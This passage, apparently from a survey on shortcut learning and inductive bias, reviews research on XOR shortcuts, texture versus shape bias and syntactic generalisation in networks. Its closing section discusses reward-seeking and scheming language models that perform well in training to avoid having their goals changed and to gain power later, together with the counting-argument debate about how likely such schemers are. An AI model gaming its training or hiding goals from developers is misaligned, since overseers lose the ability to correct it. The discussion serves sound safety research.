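In these simplified models, the network could usually read the core feature directly from the input. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a core rule that requires combining two inputs. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but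 a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

The proof is for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by stochastic gradient descent. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 when each list has 10,000 numbers.

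The last phase takes up most of training. The network already gets most examples right by a wide margin, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly and the gradient for learning XOR becomes exponentially small. By the time a network could have learned XOR without a shortcut, this network relies on the shortcut almost completely. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong.

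The proof requires the share of exceptions λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. If λ stays fixed, the network may eventually learn XOR. In simulations with enough exceptions, several hidden units began to pick up XOR at around step 500. Other units kept following the shortcut, so the network learned the core rule without forgetting the easy one. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised single unit, in which XOR grows at the rate

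2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. In this model, the network will eventually learn the core rule even if separating examples are rare, but training may end long before then. The theory does not distinguish availability from simplicity, because the shortcut is both easier to learn and the simpler rule.

### Texture or shape

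Photographs pose a similar choice, since an object's texture and shape both help to identify it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) devised the conflict test, which uses pictures of one object with the texture of another. They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For the networks, this figure ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, and it was 22.1% for ResNet-50.

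Texture works well as a shortcut on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and its five best guesses included the right category for 70.0% of the photographs. They then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. On these pictures, the patch network's five best guesses included the right category only 10.0% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, so its architecture can learn to rely on shape.

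Shape can be as easy to learn as texture, or easier. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter was the shape and the small ones were the texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn the large letter than the small one.

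The researchers trace much of the texture bias to how developers prepare the photographs. Standard training uses random crops, some of which cover as little as 8% of a picture. A crop of an elephant's flank keeps the texture but loses the outline, which makes shape less predictive. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series, they kept random cropping and added one change after another:

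| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds a change) | Shape score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortion of more pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of all answers that matched the shape also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, so worse recognition of texture does not fully explain the higher scores. The loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests that the distortions removed some useful information about texture.

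Architecture made less difference. A ResNet-50 with attention layers, which combine information from different places according to their content, in place of its convolutions scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary one. The networks also retained information about shape. A simple classifier using ResNet-50's activations from near the end of the network could name the shape in 66.2% of the conflict pictures, where guessing would give 6.25%. ResNet-50 did not fully use this information, much as the maze network tracked the cheese but often went to the corner.

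### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers often score higher on shape than convolutional networks. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues found this for the networks they compared in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021). In *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), a large vision transformer scored 55.35% and a ResNet-50 scored 26.17%, but a very small transformer scored only 29.37%. These networks differ in size and training as well as architecture.

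Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared a vision transformer more closely with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The two were about the same size and both reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but the transformer still relied more on shape. The gap was much smaller between versions trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to their captions, and both scored higher on shape than the versions trained on labels. The paper also cites a shape score of 87% for a transformer with 22 billion parameters. Architecture seems to have some effect, but training can nearly remove the difference between these two.

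### Is the bias in the network or in the test?

In the conflict test's pictures, the conflicting texture covers the background as well as the object. When Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background to white in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, every network's shape score rose, and the vision transformers reached 70–80%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape score about as much as training on repainted photographs did. Removing the background texture doesn't change the network, so part of the original score reflects how much of each test picture the texture covers.

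Burgert and colleagues add two objections. The "texture" in these pictures often includes colours and parts of outlines, such as the contours of a chair. And people answered by clicking icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

When Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, the qualitative difference between people and networks was smaller than the conflict test suggests. Shuffling small patches lowered accuracy the most for both, but people kept 76% of their accuracy, while the standard network, a ResNet-50, kept 28%. The same architecture with a modern training method kept 62%, close to the 64% of a vision transformer. A transformer trained with CLIP matched people at 76%. Training doesn't explain all of the variation, because some other convolutional networks with modern training kept less than 25%.

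These results undermine the claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, but they do not show that the networks ignore it. Kim and colleagues objected that Burgert and colleagues did not fully account for low-level texture, and built a test from categories that people can recognise clearly by shape or by texture alone. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. On the original conflict pictures, with all 1,000 categories available as answers, the networks' answers matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so most matched neither.

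The cues a network relies on also vary with the subject of its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, the medical networks relied more on colour, and the aerial and satellite networks relied more on texture. Colour matters for diagnosing some diseases, and fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so these networks may simply be using the most predictive cue. Showing that availability also plays a part would require measuring how well each cue predicts the labels in each data set, as Hermann and colleagues could do with their artificial data.

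## Word order or sentence structure: two grammars that fit the same sentences

Word order and phrase structure can be competing cues in language, much as texture and shape are in images. English forms a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front, so "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this result. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the structural rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb ("move"). The rules give different results when a relative clause with its own auxiliary comes between the subject and the main verb, because the clause's auxiliary then comes first.

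| Rule | Question made from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" |
|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |
| Move the main verb's auxiliary | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

Only the structural rule gives correct English. To follow that rule, a speaker has to treat "my walrus who doesn't sing" as a single phrase and skip over it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear sentences that separate the two rules, yet they all learn the structural one. He concluded that people are born with a preference for rules based on structure. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and it is a claim about inductive bias. Researchers can use neural networks to test where such a bias could come from, because they can control every sentence in a network's training data.

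### Networks that read one word at a time

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) varied the architecture and kept the task fixed. Their training set had 100,000 examples built from 75 words. In some examples the network had to turn a statement into a question, and in the rest it had to repeat the statement unchanged. Statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared only among those to be repeated, so no example turned one into a question.

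In each network, an encoder read the statement one word at a time and updated its hidden state (a list of numbers) after each word. A decoder then produced the output from that state. McCoy and colleagues tried three types of recurrent unit (the component that updates the state), called SRN, GRU and LSTM. They also varied attention, which lets the decoder look back at the encoder's earlier states. Each type of unit was tried with no attention, with attention that chooses where to look by location, and with attention that chooses by content.

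They trained each of the nine combinations 100 times. In the conflict test, they scored only the first word of the question, because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. The table gives the median share of questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
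| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

A network's architecture affects which rule it learns, in ways that would be hard to guess from grammar. Content-based attention made SRNs favour the structural rule and GRUs favour the word-order rule. With location-based attention, GRUs and LSTMs favoured opposite rules, even though they perform about equally well in most applications.

McCoy and colleagues traced part of that difference to the range of numbers each network can store. A GRU keeps the numbers in its hidden state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has a store of numbers that can grow without limit. This makes it easier for an LSTM to count words, which is one way to keep track of their order. When they limited the LSTM's numbers, its score for the structural rule rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the limit from the GRU, its score fell from 78% to 54%.

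Scores also varied with the random seed, which changed only the initial weights and the order of the training examples. SRNs with attention by content scored from 17% to 90%.

A network that moves the right auxiliary may still have no general preference for structure. McCoy and colleagues checked this with a second task, putting past-tense sentences into the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. In training, both rules always gave the same verb form. Every combination that passed the ordinary test made the verb agree with the nearest noun, with median scores for the structural rule between 0% and 4%. The GRUs and SRNs that had favoured structure in questions did not do so here, so whatever bias they had was specific to the first task.

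### Trees built into the network

Linguists draw a sentence's structure as a tree, in which words join into phrases and phrases into larger ones. McCoy and colleagues built networks whose encoder and decoder both combined words in the order given by such a tree. These networks scored 99% for the structural rule on questions and 94% on tense. No other design favoured the structural rule on both tasks.

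The high scores depended on using the correct trees. When the trees simply grouped each word with everything after it, the scores fell to 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU given text with brackets marking the phrases scored 35% on questions and 0% on tense. An LSTM variant designed to discover its own trees scored 5% on both.

Tree-shaped networks can also learn the word-order rule. When the researchers included separating examples that supported it, the tree networks learned it perfectly for questions and with 99% accuracy for verbs. Their design therefore gave them a bias toward structural rules that data could override. But this bias required somebody to supply a correct analysis of every sentence, which is a large part of what a child has to learn.

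McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax the way people do may require this kind of structure in the architecture, at least if the learner has only text. Later work on transformers has weakened that conclusion considerably.

### Training long after the score stops improving

The first studies of transformers on these tasks also found that the models relied on word order, scoring below 20% for the structural rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) suspected that those studies had stopped training too soon. They trained ordinary transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each depth.

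Accuracy on ordinary held-back sentences levelled off early. At that point, networks of the best depth scored under 40% for the structural rule on questions and under 50% on tense. By the end of training, their averages had risen to nearly 90% on questions and nearly 80% on tense. Grokking is an improvement on new data that comes long after a network has mastered its training data, and Murty and colleagues call this version structural grokking.

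Standard practice is to stop training when the score on held-back data stops improving. Here, those data contained no sentences on which the two rules give different answers, so the score could not show the change from one rule to the other.

Depth also mattered. Most seeds came to favour structure at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks did so rarely or never. Murty and colleagues looked inside the networks for an explanation. The size of the weights and the sparsity of attention grew at every depth, so neither distinguished the successful networks. A better guide was the similarity between a network's computation and one that combines words along a tree. This similarity increased during training at all depths but was greatest at the depth that worked best. A transformer can apparently develop some of the structure that McCoy and colleagues had to build in.

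These results also limit how far gradient starvation applies. In gradient starvation, learning an easy feature removes the errors from which a network could have learned another. These transformers learned the word-order rule first, but in many runs the structural rule still replaced it. Something in the training must have kept changing the networks after their questions were all correct.

### Predicting the statement as well as the question

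That push most likely came from the training objective. The earlier studies trained networks to produce the question when given the statement. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, in which the network predicts every word, including those in the statement, from the words before it.

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five objectives for training transformers on up to five tasks: English questions, German questions, passive sentences, changes of tense and a simpler test of verb agreement. The objectives were language modelling, producing the output from the input with an encoder and decoder, predicting only the output with a single network, choosing the right auxiliary from a list, and filling in blanks. Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on ordinary test sentences, but only language modelling led to high scores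 for the structural rule on all five tasks.

On English questions, language modelling averaged about 75% over five seeds, with some seeds at 100% and others well below. Changing the depth, width or number of attention heads did not bring any other objective up to that average. The closest was a 12-layer network trained to predict only the output, which averaged 60%, with three of its five seeds learning the structural rule perfectly. Predicting only the output also matched language modelling on German questions and passives in some configurations. Predicting the input therefore helps a network learn the structural rule but isn't strictly necessary.

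Ahuja and colleagues also retested the GRU. It did not learn the structural rule when trained for 24 passes through the data to produce questions from statements, but it did when trained as a language model for the same number of passes. Long training alone was not enough for this network, and neither a transformer nor a built-in tree was needed. However, they retested the GRU only on questions, and McCoy and colleagues had found that success on questions may not carry over to tense.

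Learning to predict the statement can affect which rule a network learns for questions. In "my walrus by the yaks does read", the form "does" depends on "walrus" and not on the nearer "yaks", so keeping track of the subject helps a network predict "does". Both rules fit the questions equally well, but they may not fit the full set of predictions equally well. A network that already represents the structure of statements may then need to learn little more to apply the structural rule to questions.

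### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also studied what happens to the word-order rule when a network starts to follow the structural rule. They switched off some of a trained network's attention heads, the units that carry information between words, without changing any weights. After 15,000 training steps, one network scored 30% for the structural rule. It scored 100% with one selection of heads left on, and 0% with another, which still handled ordinary sentences perfectly.

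The researchers could find the heads for the word-order rule from about step 6,000 and those for the structural rule from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both sets remained present for most of the rest of training. The researchers chose the heads using 100 separating examples. This selection is unlikely to have created the rules, because the same procedure found neither rule in networks with random weights.

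When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fitted only the structural rule, they could no longer find heads that followed the word-order rule, even after trying 128 settings of the search. Ambiguous data seem to have kept both rules alive. (In networks with a single head per layer, the researchers found neither, and nobody has explained what those networks do.)

### Which grammar is simpler?

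Ahuja and colleagues argue that the relative simplicity of the rules changes once a network has to model whole sentences, even though "move the first auxiliary" looks like the simpler rule. They tested this by writing complete grammars for the verb agreement task.

Each grammar is a set of rules for building sentences, with a probability for each rule. Given data D, Bayes' theorem scores a grammar G by

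P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) · P(G)

P(D | G) measures how well the grammar G fits the data D, and P(G) is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The structural grammar builds phrases out of smaller phrases. The word-order grammar adds one word at a time from left to right and makes each verb agree with the latest noun. For comparison, the researchers included a list of memorised sentence types and a minimal grammar in which any word can follow any other.

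They used only sentence types that both main grammars can produce. The table gives logarithms, so the two parts can be added together, and the number closest to zero is best.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Word order | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Memorised list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
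| Any word after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types of sentence, the structural grammar wins because it is much shorter, with 38 rules compared to 63 for the word-order grammar. It needs fewer rules because it can use the same ones for a phrase wherever the phrase occurs. Transformers trained on these sentences almost always followed the structural rule. With 12 types, the minimal grammar wins, and transformers trained on those sentences followed neither rule more often than the other.

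This is better evidence for simplicity than most because the scores do not depend on any network, which avoids the circularity of measuring how simple a cue is by how easily a network learns it. But it comes from only two data sets. With 12 types, the structural grammar still scored better than the word-order grammar, so comparing just those two would have predicted a preference that the transformers did not have. The prediction succeeds only because the researchers also considered a grammar that expresses neither rule.

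Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) raise another objection in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. Even if the structural grammar is simpler, a score for the finished grammar doesn't explain why networks learn the word-order rule first, or why networks trained with some random seeds never abandon it. Qin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the mix of training sentences.

### Sentences that tip the choice without separating the rules

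In half of the training examples for the question task, the network only has to repeat a statement. Qin and colleagues found that these statements determine which rule a network learns, even though copying "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" gives no information about which auxiliary to move in a question.

They distinguished centre-embedded statements, which have a clause between the subject and its verb, from right-branching ones, which have extra clauses at the end. They varied the mixture of statements to be copied, kept the questions the same, and trained networks from 50 random seeds on each mixture. The networks strongly favoured the structural rule when every statement was centre-embedded, but none of the 50 learned it when no statements were centre-embedded.

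Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the structural rule markedly less common. Networks whose statements were 99% right-branching consistently followed the word-order rule, but removing the remaining 1%, about 500 centre-embedded statements, left them following neither rule. They chose the correct auxiliary about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing randomly among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't". Presumably they needed to see some centre-embedded clauses before they could apply any rule to them.

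This fits with the effect of the training objective. A language model has to connect the verb in a centre-embedded statement with a subject several words back, whereas in a right-branching statement it can usually rely on the nearest noun. Networks that only had to copy the statement did not need that connection, which may be why McCoy and colleagues' networks gained little from centre-embedded sentences.

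The mixture also affected how steady a network was. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged how much its score changed between tests. A network whose score alternates between 20% and 80% has an average change of 60 points, while one that sticks to either rule has an average close to zero. On mixed data, many runs' scores swung back and forth until the end of training, although their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. The steady runs all settled at 0% or 100%. With 10% right-branching statements, some seeds settled on one rule and some on the other.

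When a run is unsteady, the result of a conflict test depends partly on when training stopped. This may explain some of the variation between seeds that other studies report. A single test at the end of training can't distinguish a network that has settled on a mixture of the two grammars from one that is still shifting between them.

Qin and colleagues then varied the number of sentence structures among the statements, keeping the number of statements at 50,000. With fewer than five structures, training was steady but the networks only memorised. They applied the structural rule to sentences built like the ones they had copied, and guessed on the rest. With about 5 to 20 structures, training became unsteady. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the structural rule.

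However, more variety does not always lead networks to the sentence-structure rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, greater variety in the remaining 1% made networks settle on the word-order rule. Variety made them adopt a general rule, and the most common kind of sentence determined which one.

### A position or a pattern

The role of variety is easier to analyse in a task with only two simple solutions. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of this form, where the network has to supply the final symbol:

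(ℓ random symbols), trigger, answer, (ℓ random symbols), trigger, answer

The network can find the earlier trigger and copy the symbol that followed it. A part of a network that does this is called an induction head, and it works wherever the trigger appears. Because both stretches of random symbols have the same length ℓ, the network can also use position to find the answer. When ℓ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer to copy is at position 5. Both methods are always right in training, but they give different answers when the two stretches differ in length.

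Kawata and colleagues worked out how the first steps of training change a one-layer transformer. Each training sequence strengthens two links at once. One is based on position and directs attention from, for example, position 9 to position 5. The other is based on content and directs attention to whatever followed the same trigger before. If the length ℓ varies, each length strengthens a different positional link, such as 9 to 5, 11 to 6 or 13 to 7, so each of these links gets only a share of the training. The content link is the same for every length and keeps its full strength.

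The balance between them depends on the ratio

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ. If every sequence has ℓ = 3, R is 1. If ℓ is spread evenly from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues proved that the network learns the general method when R is below a certain threshold, and that it fails on some new sequences when R is above a slightly higher one. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different triggers, since the link based on content then has to be learned separately for each trigger.

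The proof covers a simplified network that takes one large training step for each of its two sets of weights and receives the previous symbol as part of its input. In a three-layer transformer trained in the usual way, more varied lengths had the same effect, though the change was less sharp.

None of the added sequences separates the two methods, but ambiguous sequences of other lengths still weaken the shortcut. More sequences with ℓ = 3 would not, just as more red triangles would not help in the grid of colours and shapes. Varying the length works partly because this transformer has a separate input for each position and has to learn the shortcut piece by piece. A network that could represent "copy the symbol halfway along" as a single rule for every length might keep the shortcut as lengths vary. Kawata and colleagues do not establish what happens when a network represents positions relative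 to one another.

### What a network has read before

All these networks started from random weights. Most language models in use are pre-trained on a large body of text before they are applied to a new task, and this changes which rule they learn. *Coloring the Blank Slate*, by Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), reports that pre-training leads even sequence-to-sequence models, which had followed word order when trained from scratch, to prefer the structural rule. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, pre-trained transformers on text such as Wikipedia or speech to children, and found that with enough of it the models learned to form questions by the structural rule.

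In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much text this takes for RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They pre-trained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and included the public version of RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion.

They then fine-tuned the models to sort sentences into two classes. In each of 20 tasks, a linguistic feature and a surface feature fitted the labels equally well. For example, every sentence in one class might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in total, using three learning rates and several versions of each task.

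A model can only prefer a feature it can detect, so the researchers first trained the models on each feature alone. The models learned most of the features, even after 1 million words of pre-training. But those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly at detecting whether a sentence contains an adjective and whether it has a certain construction with an infinitive.

The models needed far more text to prefer the linguistic features. On fully ambiguous data, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words used the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still used the surface feature much of the time.

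Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that supported only the linguistic feature. Models pretrained on more text needed fewer of these sentences to generalize by that feature.

| Words of pre-training | Share of separating examples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
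| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly so at 0% |

The training sets had about 10,000 sentences, so 0.1% is ten sentences. That was enough for the largest model to rely on irregular past-tense verbs instead of capital letters, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred. An agent or classifier that has learned only its current task lacks this advantage from earlier training.

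The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without separating examples, but they relied heavily on whether each word began with a capital letter. Only the 30-billion-word model usually ignored the word "the" even when its presence predicted the label perfectly.

These models differ in more than the amount of text. There is only one 30-billion-word model, which another group trained on a wider range of sources, and the researchers used smaller networks for some of the smaller amounts of text. The preference on fully ambiguous data appears between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and no model falls in that range. The trend among the four smaller amounts supports the conclusion that training on more text strengthens the preference, but the size of the increase from 1 billion to 30 billion words is uncertain.

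The gap between detecting a feature and relying on it is harder to dismiss. ResNet-50 also retained information about shape that it did not fully use. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that language models need much more text to learn which features matter than to learn the features themselves.

### At the scale of a child's experience

Children have heard an estimated 6 million to 60 million words by the age of five, so thirty billion words is at least 500 times as much. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) therefore trained transformers, LSTMs and simple statistical models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech.

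Yang and colleagues confirmed that questions that separate the two grammars are rare. An earlier estimate put such questions at less than 0.1% of the sentences addressed to children, and Yang and colleagues counted 0.22% in their own material. Besides questions, they tested the models on three constructions that linguists cite in the same debate, including the choice between "himself" and "herself" when a sentence mentions several people. They also controlled how many direct examples of each construction the models saw.

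The neural models did better than chance after only 10 million words, which counts against the claim that a learner must have inborn rules of syntax to make any progress with these constructions. But the test is easier than the one McCoy and colleagues used. It pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "Did the man who read the book will leave?", and a model can favour the correct sentence without having a rule that it always applies. Scoring above chance also falls far short of children's performance, since children consistently use the structural rule from about age four and a half.

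The models improved more slowly than children do as the amount of text grew, and neither more text nor more direct examples fully explained the difference. Yang and colleagues also gave models three kinds of built-in bias, two specific to language and one general. All three improved the models' grammar overall, but each helped with only some of the disputed constructions.

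## Doing the task or seeking the reward: language models trained by reinforcement

After pre-training a language model, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a grader scores the result. The grader may be a set of software tests or a second model that estimates how good an answer is. The model could learn a new kind of proxy goal, which is to pursue a high score directly. The agent in CoinRun learned to go right instead of getting the coin, but nothing in its training could have given it the idea of a score. A language model gets that idea from its pre-training text, which describes exams, software tests and the training of AI systems.

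Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program, and the grader runs tests on the result. At least three motives lead to the same repair. A model with the intended goal repairs the program because its user wants it to work. A reward-seeker repairs it to pass the tests. A schemer has some other long-term aim, and it repairs the program because a good score makes developers more likely to deploy the model with that aim intact.

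*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a training-gamer as a model that understands how developers are training it and aims for reward within the episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to earn reward. A schemer is a training-gamer that seeks this reward to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Some schemers would seek reward specifically to keep training from changing their goals.

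In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins changed the agents' behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that more varied training may not help in the same way here. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour on a new task, a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly will also behave as intended and earn full reward. A reward-seeker and a model that aims to do the task behave differently in training only where the grader makes a mistake, and there the reward-seeker earns more.

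### Counting the possible motives

Some researchers argue that unintended motives are more likely than intended ones because there are more of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument: if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and nothing strongly favours Ys, we should expect it to draw an X.

Carlsmith applies this to schemers. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good scores would help it whether it wanted to make paperclips or prove theorems. Schemers therefore outnumber other models among the possible high scorers, and other things being equal, training should produce one. He puts more trust in a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves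 substantial weight unless someone can say why training would avoid it.

A related argument appeals to simplicity. Almost any goal can lead a model to scheme, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple goal, while the intended goal may be complicated. Carlsmith gives this argument little extra weight because any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer's simpler goal would therefore reduce only the complexity of directing the model's motives at one concept instead of another.

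Carlsmith also sees reasons why training might not produce schemers. Complying might not protect a model's goal, because training could keep changing it anyway. A schemer must spend effort working out why compliance serves its aim and whether it has a chance to escape, which could lower its score. And before a model understands its training, it has no reason to hide a goal that conflicts with the reward, so training penalises that goal. Weighing all this, he personally judged the chance of scheming to be about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on varied, long tasks.

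### What the count leaves out

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail at almost everything. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

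functions fit the training data, a number with about 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. In practice, trained networks do learn to add.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Yet their weights were close to those of an ordinarily trained network that scored 98.5%.

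Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing is known to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A die has six faces, which suggests a probability of one in six for each. But it also has countless orientations, and if all were equally likely, dice would often land on a corner. Counting goals likewise doesn't give their probabilities without a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each possible result of training gets.

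Defenders of the argument largely agree that it needs a measure, but say that counting functions was the wrong choice. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and others argued for counting programs or settings of a network's weights. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones, as the bound on complex functions suggests, so counting settings does not predict that networks will fail at addition.

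With this measure, the counting and simplicity arguments become the same. Suppose every binary digit needed to describe a model halves its share of the weight space. Suppose also that specifying the intended goal takes 30 digits, and that scheming takes 20 digits of extra machinery for working out when to comply. A particular schemer with its own 30-digit goal then has a share of 2^(−50), about a millionth of the intended model's 2^(−30). But a schemer could have any goal, and adding up the shares for all possible goals gives schemers about 2^(−20) in total, making them about a thousand times more likely than the intended model. If the machinery took 40 digits, the intended model would be about a thousand times more likely than all the schemers combined.

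These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and both may be small. One participant in the discussion noted that a powerful AI system would already be able to plan and deceive, which reduces the extra machinery needed. Carlsmith's point about shared concepts suggests that the intended goal would also take less to represent. If both numbers are small, the argument depends on the difference between two small unknown quantities. It also depends on whether gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to their volume, for which the evidence is mixed.

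Belrose and Pope also treat the success of deep learning as evidence that networks generalise the way people want. That success supports their argument against expecting networks to fail at addition, but it is much weaker evidence about a network's motives. A reward-seeker or a schemer would also do well on new problems of the familiar kind, just as a classifier that sorts by colour does when its designer meant it to sort by shape.

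When the discussion returned to CoinRun, one reader pointed out that placing the coins randomly had worked, even though a huge number of strange rules also fit those levels. Another replied that a CoinRun agent with the wrong goal reveals it by missing coins, so training can correct it, whereas a schemer would get every coin for as long as it was in training. Both points seem right. Small game-playing agents give good evidence that a few examples separating a proxy from the intended goal can remove the proxy if the agent pursues it openly, but almost no evidence about a goal that an agent pursues partly by passing the test.

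Belrose and Pope also object that counting goals assumes a "goal slot", a part of the network that holds one goal and could as easily hold another. They think that training produces habits suited to particular situations, and that a goal is a description people apply to the resulting behaviour. The maze-solving network, which was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, fits this picture fairly well. They add that networks tend to change their outputs only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that nobody was watching.

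They conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less, at most 1/250 of Carlsmith's estimate. Their objection to counting removes one reason to think the probability is high, but to justify a figure this low they would need evidence that training actively disfavours schemers. They offer only brief considerations for that, such as the one about small changes in input.

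### Motives that cause their own selection

Counting arguments reveal little about how reinforcement learning affects a model's motives. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from that question in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They say a model has a motive to seek X if it tends to choose actions that it predicts will lead to X. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't assume that a motive is a separate part of the network. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network produced well-rewarded actions. A motive is therefore "fit" to the extent that the behaviour it causes gives that motive influence when people use the model.

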